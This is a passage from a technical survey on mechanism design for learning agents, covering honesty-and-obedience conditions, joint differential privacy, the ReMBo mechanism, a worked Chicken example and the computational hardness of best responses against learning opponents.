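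Randomness can also come from the market. If bidders' values change from round to round, the usual loser sometimes wins, so its agent keeps learning without any help. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the problem arises when the ranking of bidders is stable, which they consider realistic for ad auctions over a day or a week.

Their guarantee covers agents that maximise profit and never bid above the reported value, but not advertisers who report budgets or cost targets. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that such advertisers can gain by misreporting in every truthful auction, randomised or not, that treats bidders symmetrically and is unaffected by the overall scale of bids. The theorem doesn't cover the staircase auction, where doubling a bid doubles the chance of winning, but nobody has shown that this auction leads such advertisers to report truthfully.

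Randomness also doesn't prevent side payments. If the staircase auction is used in 1% of rounds, an agent that values the item at 0.5 but always bids zero loses only about 0.0006 per round. A rival that values the item at 1 could pay the agent slightly more than that for each zero bid and save nearly 0.5 on the price.

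## How a recommender mechanism works when it recommends policies

A navigation app can ask drivers for their destinations and suggest routes, but it can't decide where they drive the way an auctioneer decides who gets a painting. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, call this kind of scheme a *recommender mechanism*. It takes reports from whoever chooses to participate and suggests what each of them should do. It can't enforce its suggestions, and it doesn't pay or charge anyone. People can therefore stay out, lie, ignore the advice, or both lie and ignore it, and the designer has to make all of these unattractive.

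### Honesty and obedience

The standard condition comes from *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (Myerson, 1982). It concerns the trusted mediator from the background section, who hears confidential reports and privately recommends an action to each participant. The mediator follows a rule that everyone knows in advance and that may involve chance.

Let $\mu(a\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action $a$ when the reported types are $\theta$. Let $\delta_i$ be any rule that participant $i$ might use to turn advice into action, such as "always do the opposite". If types are independent, honesty and obedience are optimal when

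$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\sum_a \mu(a\mid\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(a;\theta_i)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\sum_a \mu(a\mid\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\,u_i(\delta_i(a_i),a_{-i};\theta_i)$$

for every participant, every true type $\theta_i$, every report $\theta_i'$ and every rule $\delta_i$.

The condition has two special cases, both covered in the background section. If each participant has only one possible type, reports are irrelevant and the condition defines a correlated equilibrium. If participants always obey, it is ordinary incentive compatibility. A mechanism can meet both of these narrower requirements and still fail the full condition, because a participant who gains nothing by lying and then obeying may gain by lying and then disobeying. With two types and two actions, a participant has two possible reports and four ways to map recommendations to actions, which makes eight plans.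 The honest and obedient plan has to do at least as well as the other seven.

The mediator gives its advice privately, which helps it get honest reports. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies competing firms that report to a common mediator, much as landlords in the United States have supplied data to RealPage, whose software recommends rents. A firm that lies can also reset its price, so what it gains from a report depends only on the average price its rivals will charge and how much the advice reveals about those prices. Reporting low demand leads the mediator to recommend lower prices to the firm's rivals, which hurts the firm, but the mediator can compensate it with better information.

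Dai and Merotto prove that this can work when the firms' private information concerns demand, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When the private information concerns costs, no mediator can get the firms to reveal anything that changes the outcome. Public announcements do worse than a mediator. In the demand case, they convey nothing if equilibrium prices exceed marginal cost, because a firm's announcement can influence its rivals' prices but not what the firm itself learns.

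### Why honesty is easier in large games

A mechanism can treat the agents' reports as true, compute an equilibrium of the resulting game and advise each agent to play its part in it. By the definition of an equilibrium, an agent that has reported honestly then gains nothing by disobeying. But an agent may still gain by misreporting, because its report may change which equilibrium the mechanism computes.

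Kearns and colleagues give an example in which people choose between the beach and the mountains, and everyone likes company. If a fraction $p$ of them go to the beach, a beach lover gets $10p$ there and $5(1-p)$ in the mountains. A mountain lover gets $5p$ at the beach and $10(1-p)$ in the mountains. Whatever the types, everyone going to the beach is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the mountains. Suppose the mechanism sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are a minority of those who report, and to the mountains otherwise. With 51 mountain lovers and 50 beach lovers, everyone goes to the beach and each mountain lover gets 5. If one mountain lover stays out of the mechanism, the reports are tied at 50 each and the mechanism sends everyone else to the mountains, where she can join them and get 10.

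This rule is perverse, but more sensible rules can have the same weakness, since a small change in the reports can completely change the solution to an optimisation problem. One person's report can therefore change what everyone else does, even when the game is large in the sense that her action hardly affects anyone else.

The solution is to compute the equilibrium in a way that makes each person's report nearly irrelevant to everyone else's advice. Kearns and colleagues adapt *differential privacy*, a standard that computer scientists use to limit how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. Write $\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta)$ for the advice that everyone except $i$ receives. The mechanism satisfies *joint differential privacy* if

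$$\Pr[\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\in B]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\in B]+\delta$$

for every participant, every pair of reports $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$, and every set $B$ of possible advice to the others. Staying out counts as a report here. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, no participant can make any pattern of advice to the others more than about 5% likelier. The condition places no limit on how a participant's report affects her own advice, because good advice to her has to depend on her type.

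Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, turn this into a bound on what anyone can gain. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and $U$. Suppose also that, except with probability $\beta$, the mechanism recommends an approximate Nash equilibrium of the reported game, in which nobody could gain more than $\eta$ by switching actions. Then no combination of lying and disobeying gains a participant more than

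$$\eta+U(\epsilon+\delta+\beta).$$

To see why, suppose a driver lies about her destination. If the lie left everyone else's advice unchanged, she could gain at most $\eta$, because the route she would have received for an honest report was within $\eta$ of her best reply to the others. The lie does change the others' advice a little, but joint privacy limits the value of that change to $U(\epsilon+\delta)$. The last term, $U\beta$, covers the cases where the computation fails. The bound holds for every combination of types, so nobody needs to know how likely each type is.

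For traffic, the algorithm simulates drivers who take turns switching to a better route. The simulated drivers see only noisy counts of the cars on each road, and the noise hides any one driver's influence. A modest amount of noise is enough if the game is large, because each driver's report then affects the counts only a few times. Once a simulated driver has moved to her best route, many others have to move before she would want to switch again.

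The guarantee tightens slowly as the number of drivers, $n$, grows. If one driver's effect on another shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the possible gain from deviating falls roughly as $1/n^{1/4}$, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many drivers. Some gain is unavoidable, even in games where players barely affect each other. Kearns and colleagues give an example with two players choosing between two places. The first cares mostly about going to the place they prefer and slightly about avoiding the second, who wants to follow them. In the only exact equilibrium, the second player follows, so the first gains a little by misreporting their preference, which sends the second to the other place.

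### What changes if the mechanism can verify types

Kearns and colleagues' 2012 paper assumed that participants could refuse to report but could not lie. This is realistic when a hospital can test a patient's blood type, or when the law punishes firms for misstating facts about themselves. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) removed the need for verification, but only for congestion games such as traffic, where how well each player does depends on how many others use the same facilities. The 2015 paper covers both cases. With verified types, it gives a mechanism for every large game, which only has to compute an approximate correlated equilibrium. Without verification, the proof requires an approximate Nash equilibrium.

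The distinction matters because in a correlated equilibrium the advice a player receives can carry information about what the others will do, and a lie may produce more informative advice. In an example from the 2015 paper, one player doesn't care what happens, and the mediator tosses a coin to send him to the beach or the mountains. The other player gets 0.5 for going to the beach. She is either sociable, and gets an extra 1 for going to the same place as him, or antisocial, and gets an extra 1 for avoiding him. If she reports that she is sociable, the mediator sends her to the beach. If she reports that she is antisocial, it sends her wherever he isn't going.

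A sociable player who reports honestly always goes to the beach and meets him half the time, so she expects $0.5+0.5=1$. If she claims to be antisocial, she can tell from her advice where he is going. She then does the opposite of what the mediator suggests, so she always meets him and is at the beach half the time, for an expected payoff of $1+0.25=1.25$. Joint privacy doesn't prevent this, because her report has no effect on his advice.

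Kearns and colleagues' traffic mechanism avoids this problem because each recommended route is a near-best reply to the routes the others actually receive, so learning more about those routes is worth almost nothing. They left open whether some mechanism can work without verification in every large game.

### Advice one step at a time

So far each participant has acted only once. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) studies mediators for games in which players move repeatedly and learn new information as they play. Whenever a player has to move, she reports what she has just learned, the mediator recommends a single action, and she decides what to do. The mediator remembers every message, so it can use what one player reported when it advises another. It can also respond to silence or to reports that contradict each other.

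A version of the revelation principle applies, so the designer can consider only mediators for which honesty and obedience are optimal at every step. This makes the computation manageable because the players' intended strategies are fixed, and the designer only has to work out what the mediator should say. The designer can also ignore cases where several players deviate together, since an equilibrium has to deter only one deviator at a time. Zhang and Sandholm show that the best mediator can be found by solving a linear program whose size is polynomial in the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play. If players can stay silent but can't lie, the program's size grows almost in proportion to the tree's.

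This result depends on the mediator's memory. Under the usual versions of correlated equilibrium in such games, finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. In Zhang and Sandholm's framework, those versions correspond to a mediator who remembers only the conversation with the player it is currently advising.

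Step-by-step advice also gives a deviator less information to exploit, because a player who hears only her next action doesn't find out what she or anyone else would hear later. Zhang and Sandholm exclude mediators who reveal each player's whole strategy at the start. For the standard correlated equilibrium, which uses such a mediator, they listed as an open question whether a polynomial-time method could find even one, let alone the best.

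Their method has two requirements that many applications can't meet. The mediator has to keep communicating with every player throughout the game, and the designer has to write out the game tree. The smaller version of the lane-changing game from the background section has 15 drivers who each choose between two lanes three times, which gives $2^{45}$ courses of play, about 35 trillion, before counting the drivers' possible destinations. A program whose size is polynomial in the size of this tree would be too large to be useful.

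### Whole policies, handed out once

Guresti and colleagues' one-time mechanism, ReMBo, suits this situation because its designer withdraws after handing out the policies. The designer needs only a simulator that can run the game and record the rewards, not an explicit description of the game. Everyone knows how rewards depend on types and how likely each type is.

Formally, the mechanism $\mathcal M$ maps the reported types $\theta$ to a combination of policies. $\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta)$ denotes the policies for everyone except participant $i$, and $U_i$ is the expected discounted reward defined in the background section. ReMBo is incentive compatible up to $\epsilon_1$ if, for every participant,

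$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\theta_i',\,\pi_i'}\,U_i\big(\pi_i',\mathcal M_{-i}(\theta_i',\theta_{-i});\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal M(\theta);\theta_i\big)\Big]\le\epsilon_1.$$

The first term is the most that participant $i$ can earn by choosing both a report $\theta_i'$ and a policy $\pi_i'$. The report influences the policies the others receive, and $\pi_i'$ can be any policy, including one the mechanism would never recommend. The formula therefore measures double deviations directly.

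If participant $i$ refuses to report, the mechanism gives the others a separate set of policies, $\mathcal M^{n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$, which depends only on their own reports and may punish the absentee. Participation is rational up to $\epsilon_2$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi_i'}\,U_i\big(\pi_i',\mathcal M^{\,n-1}_{-i}(\theta_{-i});\theta_i\big)-U_i\big(\mathcal M(\theta);\theta_i\big)\Big]\le\epsilon_2.$$

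When both conditions hold, taking part, reporting honestly and following the recommended policy form an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium. On average over types, nobody can gain more than the larger of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ by deviating alone. The designer aims to maximize the participants' total reward subject to these limits. Without payments, the highest total reward and perfect incentives are generally incompatible, so ReMBo's training balances the two.

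The order of the maximum and the expectation affects what the incentive condition means. The usual Bayesian condition, which the background section gave in words, appears in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[U_i(y(\theta_i,\theta_{-i});\theta)\mid\theta_i\big]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[U_i(y(\theta_i',\theta_{-i});\theta)\mid\theta_i\big],$$

where $y$ is the outcome that follows from the reports. Under this condition, a participant has to settle on one report without knowing whom she faces. Guresti and colleagues instead find the best deviation for each combination of types separately and then take the average, as if she knew the others' types before choosing her lie.

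This is stricter than the usual condition. Suppose a lie gains a participant 1 against half of her possible opponents and loses her 1 against the other half. She can't tell them apart when she reports, so her average gain from lying is zero and the usual condition holds. In Guresti and colleagues' formula, the gain is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest, where honesty is better for her, so the average gain is 0.5. The bracketed difference in the incentive condition can never be negative, because honesty and obedience are among the options. If $\epsilon_1$ is zero, they must therefore be optimal for every combination of types that can occur.

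When $\epsilon_1$ is positive, the condition is more lenient than the usual one in another respect, since it also averages over the participant's *own* type. A type that occurs 1% of the time could gain 10 by deviating and add only 0.1 to the average. Averaging can obscure even more in the participation condition, because its bracket can be negative, so types that would lose by leaving can offset types that would gain. A designer who cares about rare types should look at the gain for each type separately.

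### Public, deterministic and stationary policies

Guresti and colleagues restrict the policies in three ways. All recommendations are public, so every participant sees everyone else's policy before play begins. Each policy is deterministic, meaning it never randomises. It is also *stationary*, meaning the action depends only on the current state of the game.

If honesty and obedience are optimal even when everyone knows everyone's policy, the designer doesn't have to keep the recommendations secret. In a scheme that relies on private recommendations, a leak can destroy the incentives, as in the example of the sociable player, whose advice revealed where the other player was going. Because the recommendations are public, participants see the others' policies before they choose their own, so the maximum over policies belongs inside the expectation in the incentive formula. The formula also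 puts the maximum over reports inside, even though participants report before seeing anything, so the measured gain can exceed what any participant could obtain.

Stationary policies are simpler to store and run than policies that track a growing history. Guresti and colleagues note that stochastic games always have equilibria in stationary policies, although these may involve randomising. Avoiding randomness removes a source of programming errors, but they acknowledge that it is a real restriction because some games have no equilibrium without randomness. In matching pennies, for example, a player whose choice is predictable always loses. They defend the restriction with two results about games with many players. First, a non-random equilibrium can approximate any equilibrium of a large game with private types. Second, in games without ties, players who keep switching to their best replies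 become more likely to reach a non-random equilibrium as the number of players grows. Neither result offers much support for the restriction in two-player games, which are among the games they test.

Both restrictions can also make it harder to treat participants equally. Two drivers who meet every day at a narrow bridge could take turns going first, or toss a coin. A deterministic mechanism rules out the coin toss, and stationary policies rule out taking turns unless the state records whose turn it is.

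### A worked example

In one of Guresti and colleagues' test games, a version of Chicken with private types, a player can gain from a double deviation even though neither part of it would help alone. Two players each choose to yield or dare. Each is cautious or bold with equal probability, independently of the other, and their payoffs are as follows.

| Own action | Other's action | Payoff if cautious | Payoff if bold |
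|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield | 2 | 1 |
| Yield | Dare | 1 | 0 |
| Dare | Yield | 3 | 3 |
| Dare | Dare | 0 | 1 |

A bold player does better by daring whatever the other does. A cautious player does better by doing the opposite of the other.

In one example, two players report whether they are bold or cautious, and a mechanism advises each to dare or yield. If both report cautious, one coin toss decides who should dare and who should yield. If one reports bold and the other cautious, the bold one should dare and the cautious one should yield. If both report bold, both should dare. If the players reported honestly, each recommendation is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by disobeying alone.

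If a cautious player and her opponent are both honest and obedient, she gets 3 or 1 with equal probability against a cautious opponent, and 1 against a bold one. Her average is $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot1=1.5$. If she instead claims to be bold and then obeys, she always dares. She gets 3 against a cautious opponent, who yields, and 0 against a bold one, which also averages 1.5. So lying doesn't help her either if she still obeys.

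But if the advice is public, she can claim to be bold, look at what the mechanism told her opponent, and then choose. She gets 3 by daring when her opponent will yield and 1 by yielding when her opponent will dare, for an average of 2, a gain of 0.5.

| What the cautious player does | Against a cautious opponent | Against a bold opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and obeys | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
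| Claims to be bold and obeys | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Claims to be bold, sees public advice, then chooses | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Claims to be bold, private advice, ten rounds (average per round) | 3 | 0.9 | 1.95 |

A bold player has no reason to lie. She earns an average of 2 if she is honest and at most 1.5 if she claims to be cautious, whatever she does next. A cautious player gains 0.5 by deviating, and a bold player gains nothing. Guresti and colleagues' formula averages these two gains, so this mechanism scores 0.25. That is half of what the cautious players, who make up half of all players, gain by deviating.

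Changing the coin toss wouldn't help. When two cautious players meet and one dares while the other yields, their payoffs total 4 whoever dares, but each could get 3 by claiming to be bold. A fully deterministic mechanism would have to have the same player dare every time. That player would no longer gain from lying, but the other would earn only 1 by being honest and would still get 2 by the double deviation.

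The lie benefits the player because it changes the opponent's advice so much. When a cautious player claims to be bold, the chance that a cautious opponent yields rises from one half to one. Joint differential privacy limits this kind of influence, but with only two players, the mechanism can't limit each player's influence much and still coordinate them.

### How long private advice stays private

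Suppose the mechanism gives the same advice privately and the players meet only once. A cautious player who claims to be bold always hears "dare", so she learns nothing from the advice about her opponent, who is equally likely to yield or dare. Daring gives her 3 or 0 and yielding gives her 2 or 1, so she averages 1.5 either way and the double deviation no longer benefits her.

An honest cautious player, by contrast, learns exactly what her opponent will do. If she hears "dare", the opponent will yield, and if she hears "yield", the opponent will dare. By being honest she gets information that the liar doesn't, as the low-demand firms do in Dai and Merotto's model. Public advice removes this reward for honesty because it gives the honest player and the liar the same information.

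This protection disappears quickly if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose they play ten rounds, with one coin toss at the start and the same recommended actions throughout. The liar averages 1.5 in the first round, when she has to guess. After that she has seen her opponent's action and knows it will not change, so she averages 2 in each of the other nine rounds. Her overall average is

$$\frac{1.5+9\times2}{10}=1.95,$$

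a gain of 0.45 per round over honesty. Over $T$ rounds, without discounting, the gain is $0.5\,(1-1/T)$ per round, which approaches the gain under public advice.

In this game, one round of play reveals a deterministic, stationary policy. A policy that covers many states would take longer to identify, and a randomised one longer still. Even so, the designer gains little by keeping advice private when participants interact for a long time and can watch each other. This supports Guresti and colleagues' decision to assume that everyone knows every policy. The case for private advice is stronger when participants interact only briefly or can't see what the others do.

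Policies that react to past behaviour wouldn't deter this liar. She disobeys only when her opponent dares, and daring already holds her to a payoff of 1, the lowest that any opponent can force on a cautious player who responds well. When her opponent yields, she does exactly what a bold player would do, so the opponent has no disobedience to punish.

### A designer who stays in contact

A designer who kept watching the game and could charge the players could stop the liar. A bold player never wants to yield, so anyone who claims to be bold and then yields has revealed that she lied. Suppose the designer charges her 1 for each round in which she does this. Against an opponent who dares, the liar then gets 0 whether she yields and pays or dares and obeys. Her average falls back to 1.5, and a player who really is bold never pays. ReMBo can't do this, because its designer has left and can't charge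 the players.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) develops a general framework for a designer who stays involved. In each period, an agent learns its current type and reports to the mechanism, which returns a recommendation and may restrict what the agent is allowed to do. The agent may then receive more private information before it acts. The designer might not observe the action, only a public outcome that depends on it. That outcome becomes part of the record that determines the agent's later rewards and permissions.

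The double deviation is again possible in every period, because an agent can report falsely and then choose a new action to suit its true type. Tian proves a revelation principle for this setting, so the designer can restrict attention to mechanisms in which honest reporting and obedience are jointly optimal. To check this condition, the designer finds the best action the agent's true type could take after each possible false report, and confirms that honesty followed by obedience is worth at least as much to the agent, counting both its current reward and its expected future treatment. If the designer can assign the action directly, only the reporting problem of ordinary dynamic mechanism design remains.

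The result extends to several agents, with one condition per agent. These conditions can depend on one another even when no agent's immediate payoff depends on what the others do. For example, if agents compete for the same future assignments, one agent's action can change how much another gains by obeying.

Continued contact gives the designer more ways to reward obedience, but the designer must commit in advance to how each agent's record will affect its later treatment and must have some evidence of what the agents did. In the Chicken example, the charge works only if the designer can tell when a player yields. If the designer sees only a noisy signal of the players' actions, some players who obeyed will pay the charge and some who disobeyed will avoid it.

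## How hard it is to compute a best response

The incentive conditions in the previous section compare obedience with the best policy a participant could follow instead. An agent that wants to gain by deviating has to find such a policy, and so does a designer who wants to check that no agent can gain this way. How hard it is to find depends mainly on how the other participants choose their actions.

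| How the others act | How hard it is to find a best response |
|---|---|
| By known rules that depend only on the current state | Easy, if the number of states is manageable |
| By known rules that depend on something the agent can't see | Believed intractable in the worst case |
| By unknown rules that depend on the history of play | As hard as a problem that cryptographers rely on |
| By a known learning algorithm | Believed intractable in the worst case, but easy in zero-sum games |

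### Opponents with fixed Markov policies

Suppose a driver knows every other driver's policy, and each of those policies is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and perhaps on the step number. (Stationary policies are the Markov policies that ignore the step number.) She can then treat the other drivers as part of the road. In each state $s$, she averages over their possible actions to get her own expected reward and the probability of each next state:

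$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),\qquad \bar P(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The result is an ordinary Markov decision process. Her best policy takes the action that achieves the maximum in

$$V(s)=\max_{a_i}\Big[\bar r_i(s,a_i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V(s')\Big].$$

If the trip has a last step, she starts there, with no future to consider, and works backwards. With two actions in each of 30 states, she evaluates 60 state-action pairs at each step back instead of comparing over a billion deterministic policies. She gains nothing from remembering the past or randomising, because some deterministic Markov policy does at least as well as any other policy (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*).

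*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys the complexity of this problem and many related ones. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that it is P-complete. This means a computer can solve it in polynomial time, using linear programming, but running many processors in parallel probably won't speed it up much. If the others' policies are fixed but unknown to the driver, she can learn a best response by reinforcement learning. The number of practice trips she needs is roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of her own actions, and polynomial in the length of the trip.

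Even a method that is polynomial in the number of states can be slow, because that number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If a state records which of two lanes each of 14 other drivers is in, there are $2^{14}=16{,}384$ arrangements at each point on the road. With 29 other drivers, there are over 500 million. Sometimes a coarser description is enough. If the 14 drivers are split evenly between two destinations, and drivers with the same destination follow the same policy, the state only has to record how many in each group of seven are in the first lane, which leaves $8^2=64$ combinations.

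The number of joint actions grows in the same way. In Garrido-Merchán's example, where each agent has five actions, ten agents have 9,765,625 joint actions and twenty have about $9.5\times10^{13}$. This growth matters less under ReMBo because its policies are deterministic, so the other agents have only one possible joint action in each state.

Guresti and colleagues recommend public Markov policies, which makes deviations easy to find. Suppose a driver is considering a double deviation, in which she misreports her destination and then disobeys the recommendation. If the other drivers' destinations are given, she can solve one decision process for each destination she could report, then pick the best combination of report and policy. With two destinations, this takes twice as much computation as finding the best way to disobey after an honest report.

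### Opponents with hidden information

Drivers often can't see everything that the others' policies depend on. Another car's behaviour may depend on its destination, or on data it stored earlier in the trip. A driver who lacks this information faces a *partially observed* decision process, even if she knows the policies. Her best action depends on her *belief*, which is the probability she assigns to each possible hidden state. She also has to consider how much she would learn from each action.

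Computing a best response was simple in the ten-round game of Chicken, where one round settled the liar's belief. In longer problems, the number of possible histories grows exponentially, and each may call for a different action. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 64 histories of length three and over a million of length ten. Garrido-Merchán calculates that there are about two million deterministic policies over three steps and more than $10^{105{,}000}$ over ten.

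Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This makes it at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. Without a last step, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether some policy reaches a given payoff. Discounting makes near-optimal play computable because the agent can ignore the distant future.

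A principal with several agents can face an even harder problem. Suppose a delivery firm runs a fleet of vans that can't communicate, so each van has to act only on what it has seen. Finding the fleet's best joint policy is NEXP-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. If the vans share everything they observe, the problem becomes that of a single agent with partial information.

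### Opponents that remember

Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, considered an opponent with a fixed but unknown policy that may depend on the full history of play. They proved that learning a near-best response to such an opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise, even in a game with two states and two actions per player.

In the parity problem, someone picks a secret subset of the positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled odd or even according to the number of ones in the secret positions, but a fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. If every label were correct, the learner could find the subset by solving linear equations. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers have built schemes on the assumption that none exists.

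An opponent's policy can contain such a secret. Suppose it plays 50 random moves, each 0 or 1, and then plays the parity of a secret subset of them as its last move, except that 10% of the time it plays the opposite. An agent that earns 1 for predicting the last move would be right 90% of the time if it knew the subset and 50% of the time if it guessed. But there are $2^{50}$ possible subsets, over $10^{15}$, and the agent has to solve the parity problem to do much better than guessing.

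The problem is hard partly because the agent doesn't know the opponent's policy. If it had the opponent's code, it could read off the subset. The problem is also hard because the agent is trying to exploit one particular opponent. Bai and colleagues prove their hardness result for two-player zero-sum games, and for the same games they give efficient algorithms that learn a Nash equilibrium, which guarantees a minimum payoff against any opponent.

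The result also limits no-regret learning over many steps. The guarantees in the background section compare an agent with its best fixed action. To achieve vanishing regret against the best fixed *policy* in a stochastic game, an agent has to solve the parity problem too, even if the opponent chooses all its policies in advance and each one is Markov.

Opponents that react to the agent create another obstacle, which more computing can't remove. Suppose one first move, left or right, makes an opponent cooperate for ever and the other makes it never cooperate, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the agent chooses wrongly, it can't undo the move, and its loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures regret against the best strategy the agent could have used, given how its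 opponents would have reacted. It shows that this regret is linear in the worst case. Regret can grow more slowly only with limits on how much the strategies remember and on how much the comparison strategy changes over time.

Ordinary regret doesn't account for these reactions. In Liu and colleagues' version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who use tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) average 0.6 each, compared with 0.2 if both always defect. Yet tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret, because that measure assumes the opponent would have kept cooperating with a defector.

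An exact best response may not be computable. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable Strategies and Discounted Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. Such a strategy might, for example, run a program during the game and use its output to decide which of two otherwise equal moves to penalise many rounds later. To choose the right move every time, an opponent would have to predict the output of programs that may never finish. This matters less for an agent that needs only a nearly optimal payoff. An agent that knows the strategy and discounts later payoffs can get as close to the best payoff as it likes by looking far enough ahead, although the search may take exponentially long.

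### Opponents that learn

A learning algorithm such as multiplicative weights also reacts to history, but by a rule that an opponent can know completely. In this section, the *optimiser* is the agent looking for a best response, and the *learner* is its opponent. The optimiser knows both players' payoffs and the learner's update rule, so it can simulate how the learner would respond to any sequence of actions. It still has to choose the sequence, and an action with a low immediate payoff may change what the learner does for many rounds. The section on steering covers how much the optimiser can gain by planning ahead.

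Against multiplicative weights, the state of this planning problem is how often the optimiser has played each of its own actions. With two actions, there are only 1,001 possible counts after 1,000 rounds, so the optimiser can work backwards as before, but with ten actions there are about $3\times10^{21}$.

In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) gave the first evidence that no efficient algorithm works in general. The learner they study plays a best response to the history of play in every round. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee the optimiser a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of its best total payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\epsilon$.

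Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, point out that this result rules out little, because its proof shows only that an efficient optimiser may lose a constant amount over the whole game, which is negligible per round when the game is long. The learner in that proof is also not a no-regret learner, and it has as many actions as there are rounds. Assos and colleagues prove a much stronger result for multiplicative weights, in which the optimiser's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds $T$. Their proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem where every distance is 1 or 2. The optimiser's actions are journeys between pairs of cities, and a high-payoff sequence of actions traces a good tour. The result holds even if the learner adapts very slowly, with a learning rate of $T^{-0.99}$.

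*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to mean-based learners in general. The theorem uses a precise definition of mean-based. Let $S_t(b)$ be the total payoff that action $b$ would have earned the learner before round $t$, and let $y_t(b)$ be the probability that the learner plays $b$ in round $t$. The learner is $\gamma_T$*-mean-based* if $y_t(b)\le\gamma_T$ whenever some other action $b'$ has $S_t(b')>S_t(b)+\gamma_T T$.

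Let $R^\star_{\text{pure}}(T)$ be the most that the optimiser could earn over $T$ rounds by playing a single action in each, and let $R_{\text{alg}}(T)$ be what its algorithm actually earns. Choose any $\beta$ in $(0,1]$ and any rational $\zeta$ with $0<\zeta<\beta/2$. The theorem then provides an absolute constant $c>0$ and a family of games that a computer can construct in polynomial time. In these games:

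- All payoffs are rational, the optimiser's between 0 and 1 and the learner's between −1 and 1.
- Each player has at most $T^\beta$ actions.
- The learner's scores all start at zero.

Now take any fixed, deterministic, $\gamma_T$-mean-based learning rule for which $\gamma_T T=o(T^{1-\zeta})$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimiser can guarantee

$$R_{\text{alg}}(T)\ge R^\star_{\text{pure}}(T)-cT+o(T)$$

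on every game in the family, at all sufficiently large values of $T$ that the construction uses. The term $o(T)$ is an error that becomes negligible relative to $T$, uniformly across the games. The optimiser may choose a probability distribution over its actions in every round, provided it writes out the probabilities as rational numbers. The benchmark can't randomise, so the comparison favours the optimiser, and the task is still intractable. Multiplicative weights satisfies the condition on $\gamma_T$ if its learning rate is $T^{-(1-\alpha)}$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and $\zeta$ is also smaller than $\alpha$.

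### Activate a vertex, then harvest it

The proof turns a hard problem about graphs into a game. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Dinur and Safra showed in 2005 that it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of graph. Graphs of both kinds have $K$ groups of $r$ vertices, with an edge between every two vertices in the same group. In the first kind, some independent set contains a vertex from every group, while in the second, no independent set has more than $K/128$ vertices.

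Given a graph with $N$ vertices, the optimiser has one setup action and two actions for each vertex $v$, which are to activate it and to harvest it. The learner has a neutral action, a rewarding action for each vertex, and an alarm for each vertex and each edge. The optimiser earns 1 when it harvests $v$ while the learner plays the rewarding action for $v$, and nothing otherwise. Let $P$, $A_v$ and $H_v$ be the number of rounds so far in which the optimiser has played setup, activated $v$ and harvested $v$. The learner's payoffs give its actions these total scores:

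| Learner's action | Total score |
|---|---|
| Neutral | $0$ |
| Rewarding action for $v$ | $A_v-H_v-P/N$ |
| Alarm for $v$ | $A_v-3P/(2N)$ |
| Alarm for the edge between $u$ and $v$ | $A_u+A_v-3P/(2N)$ |

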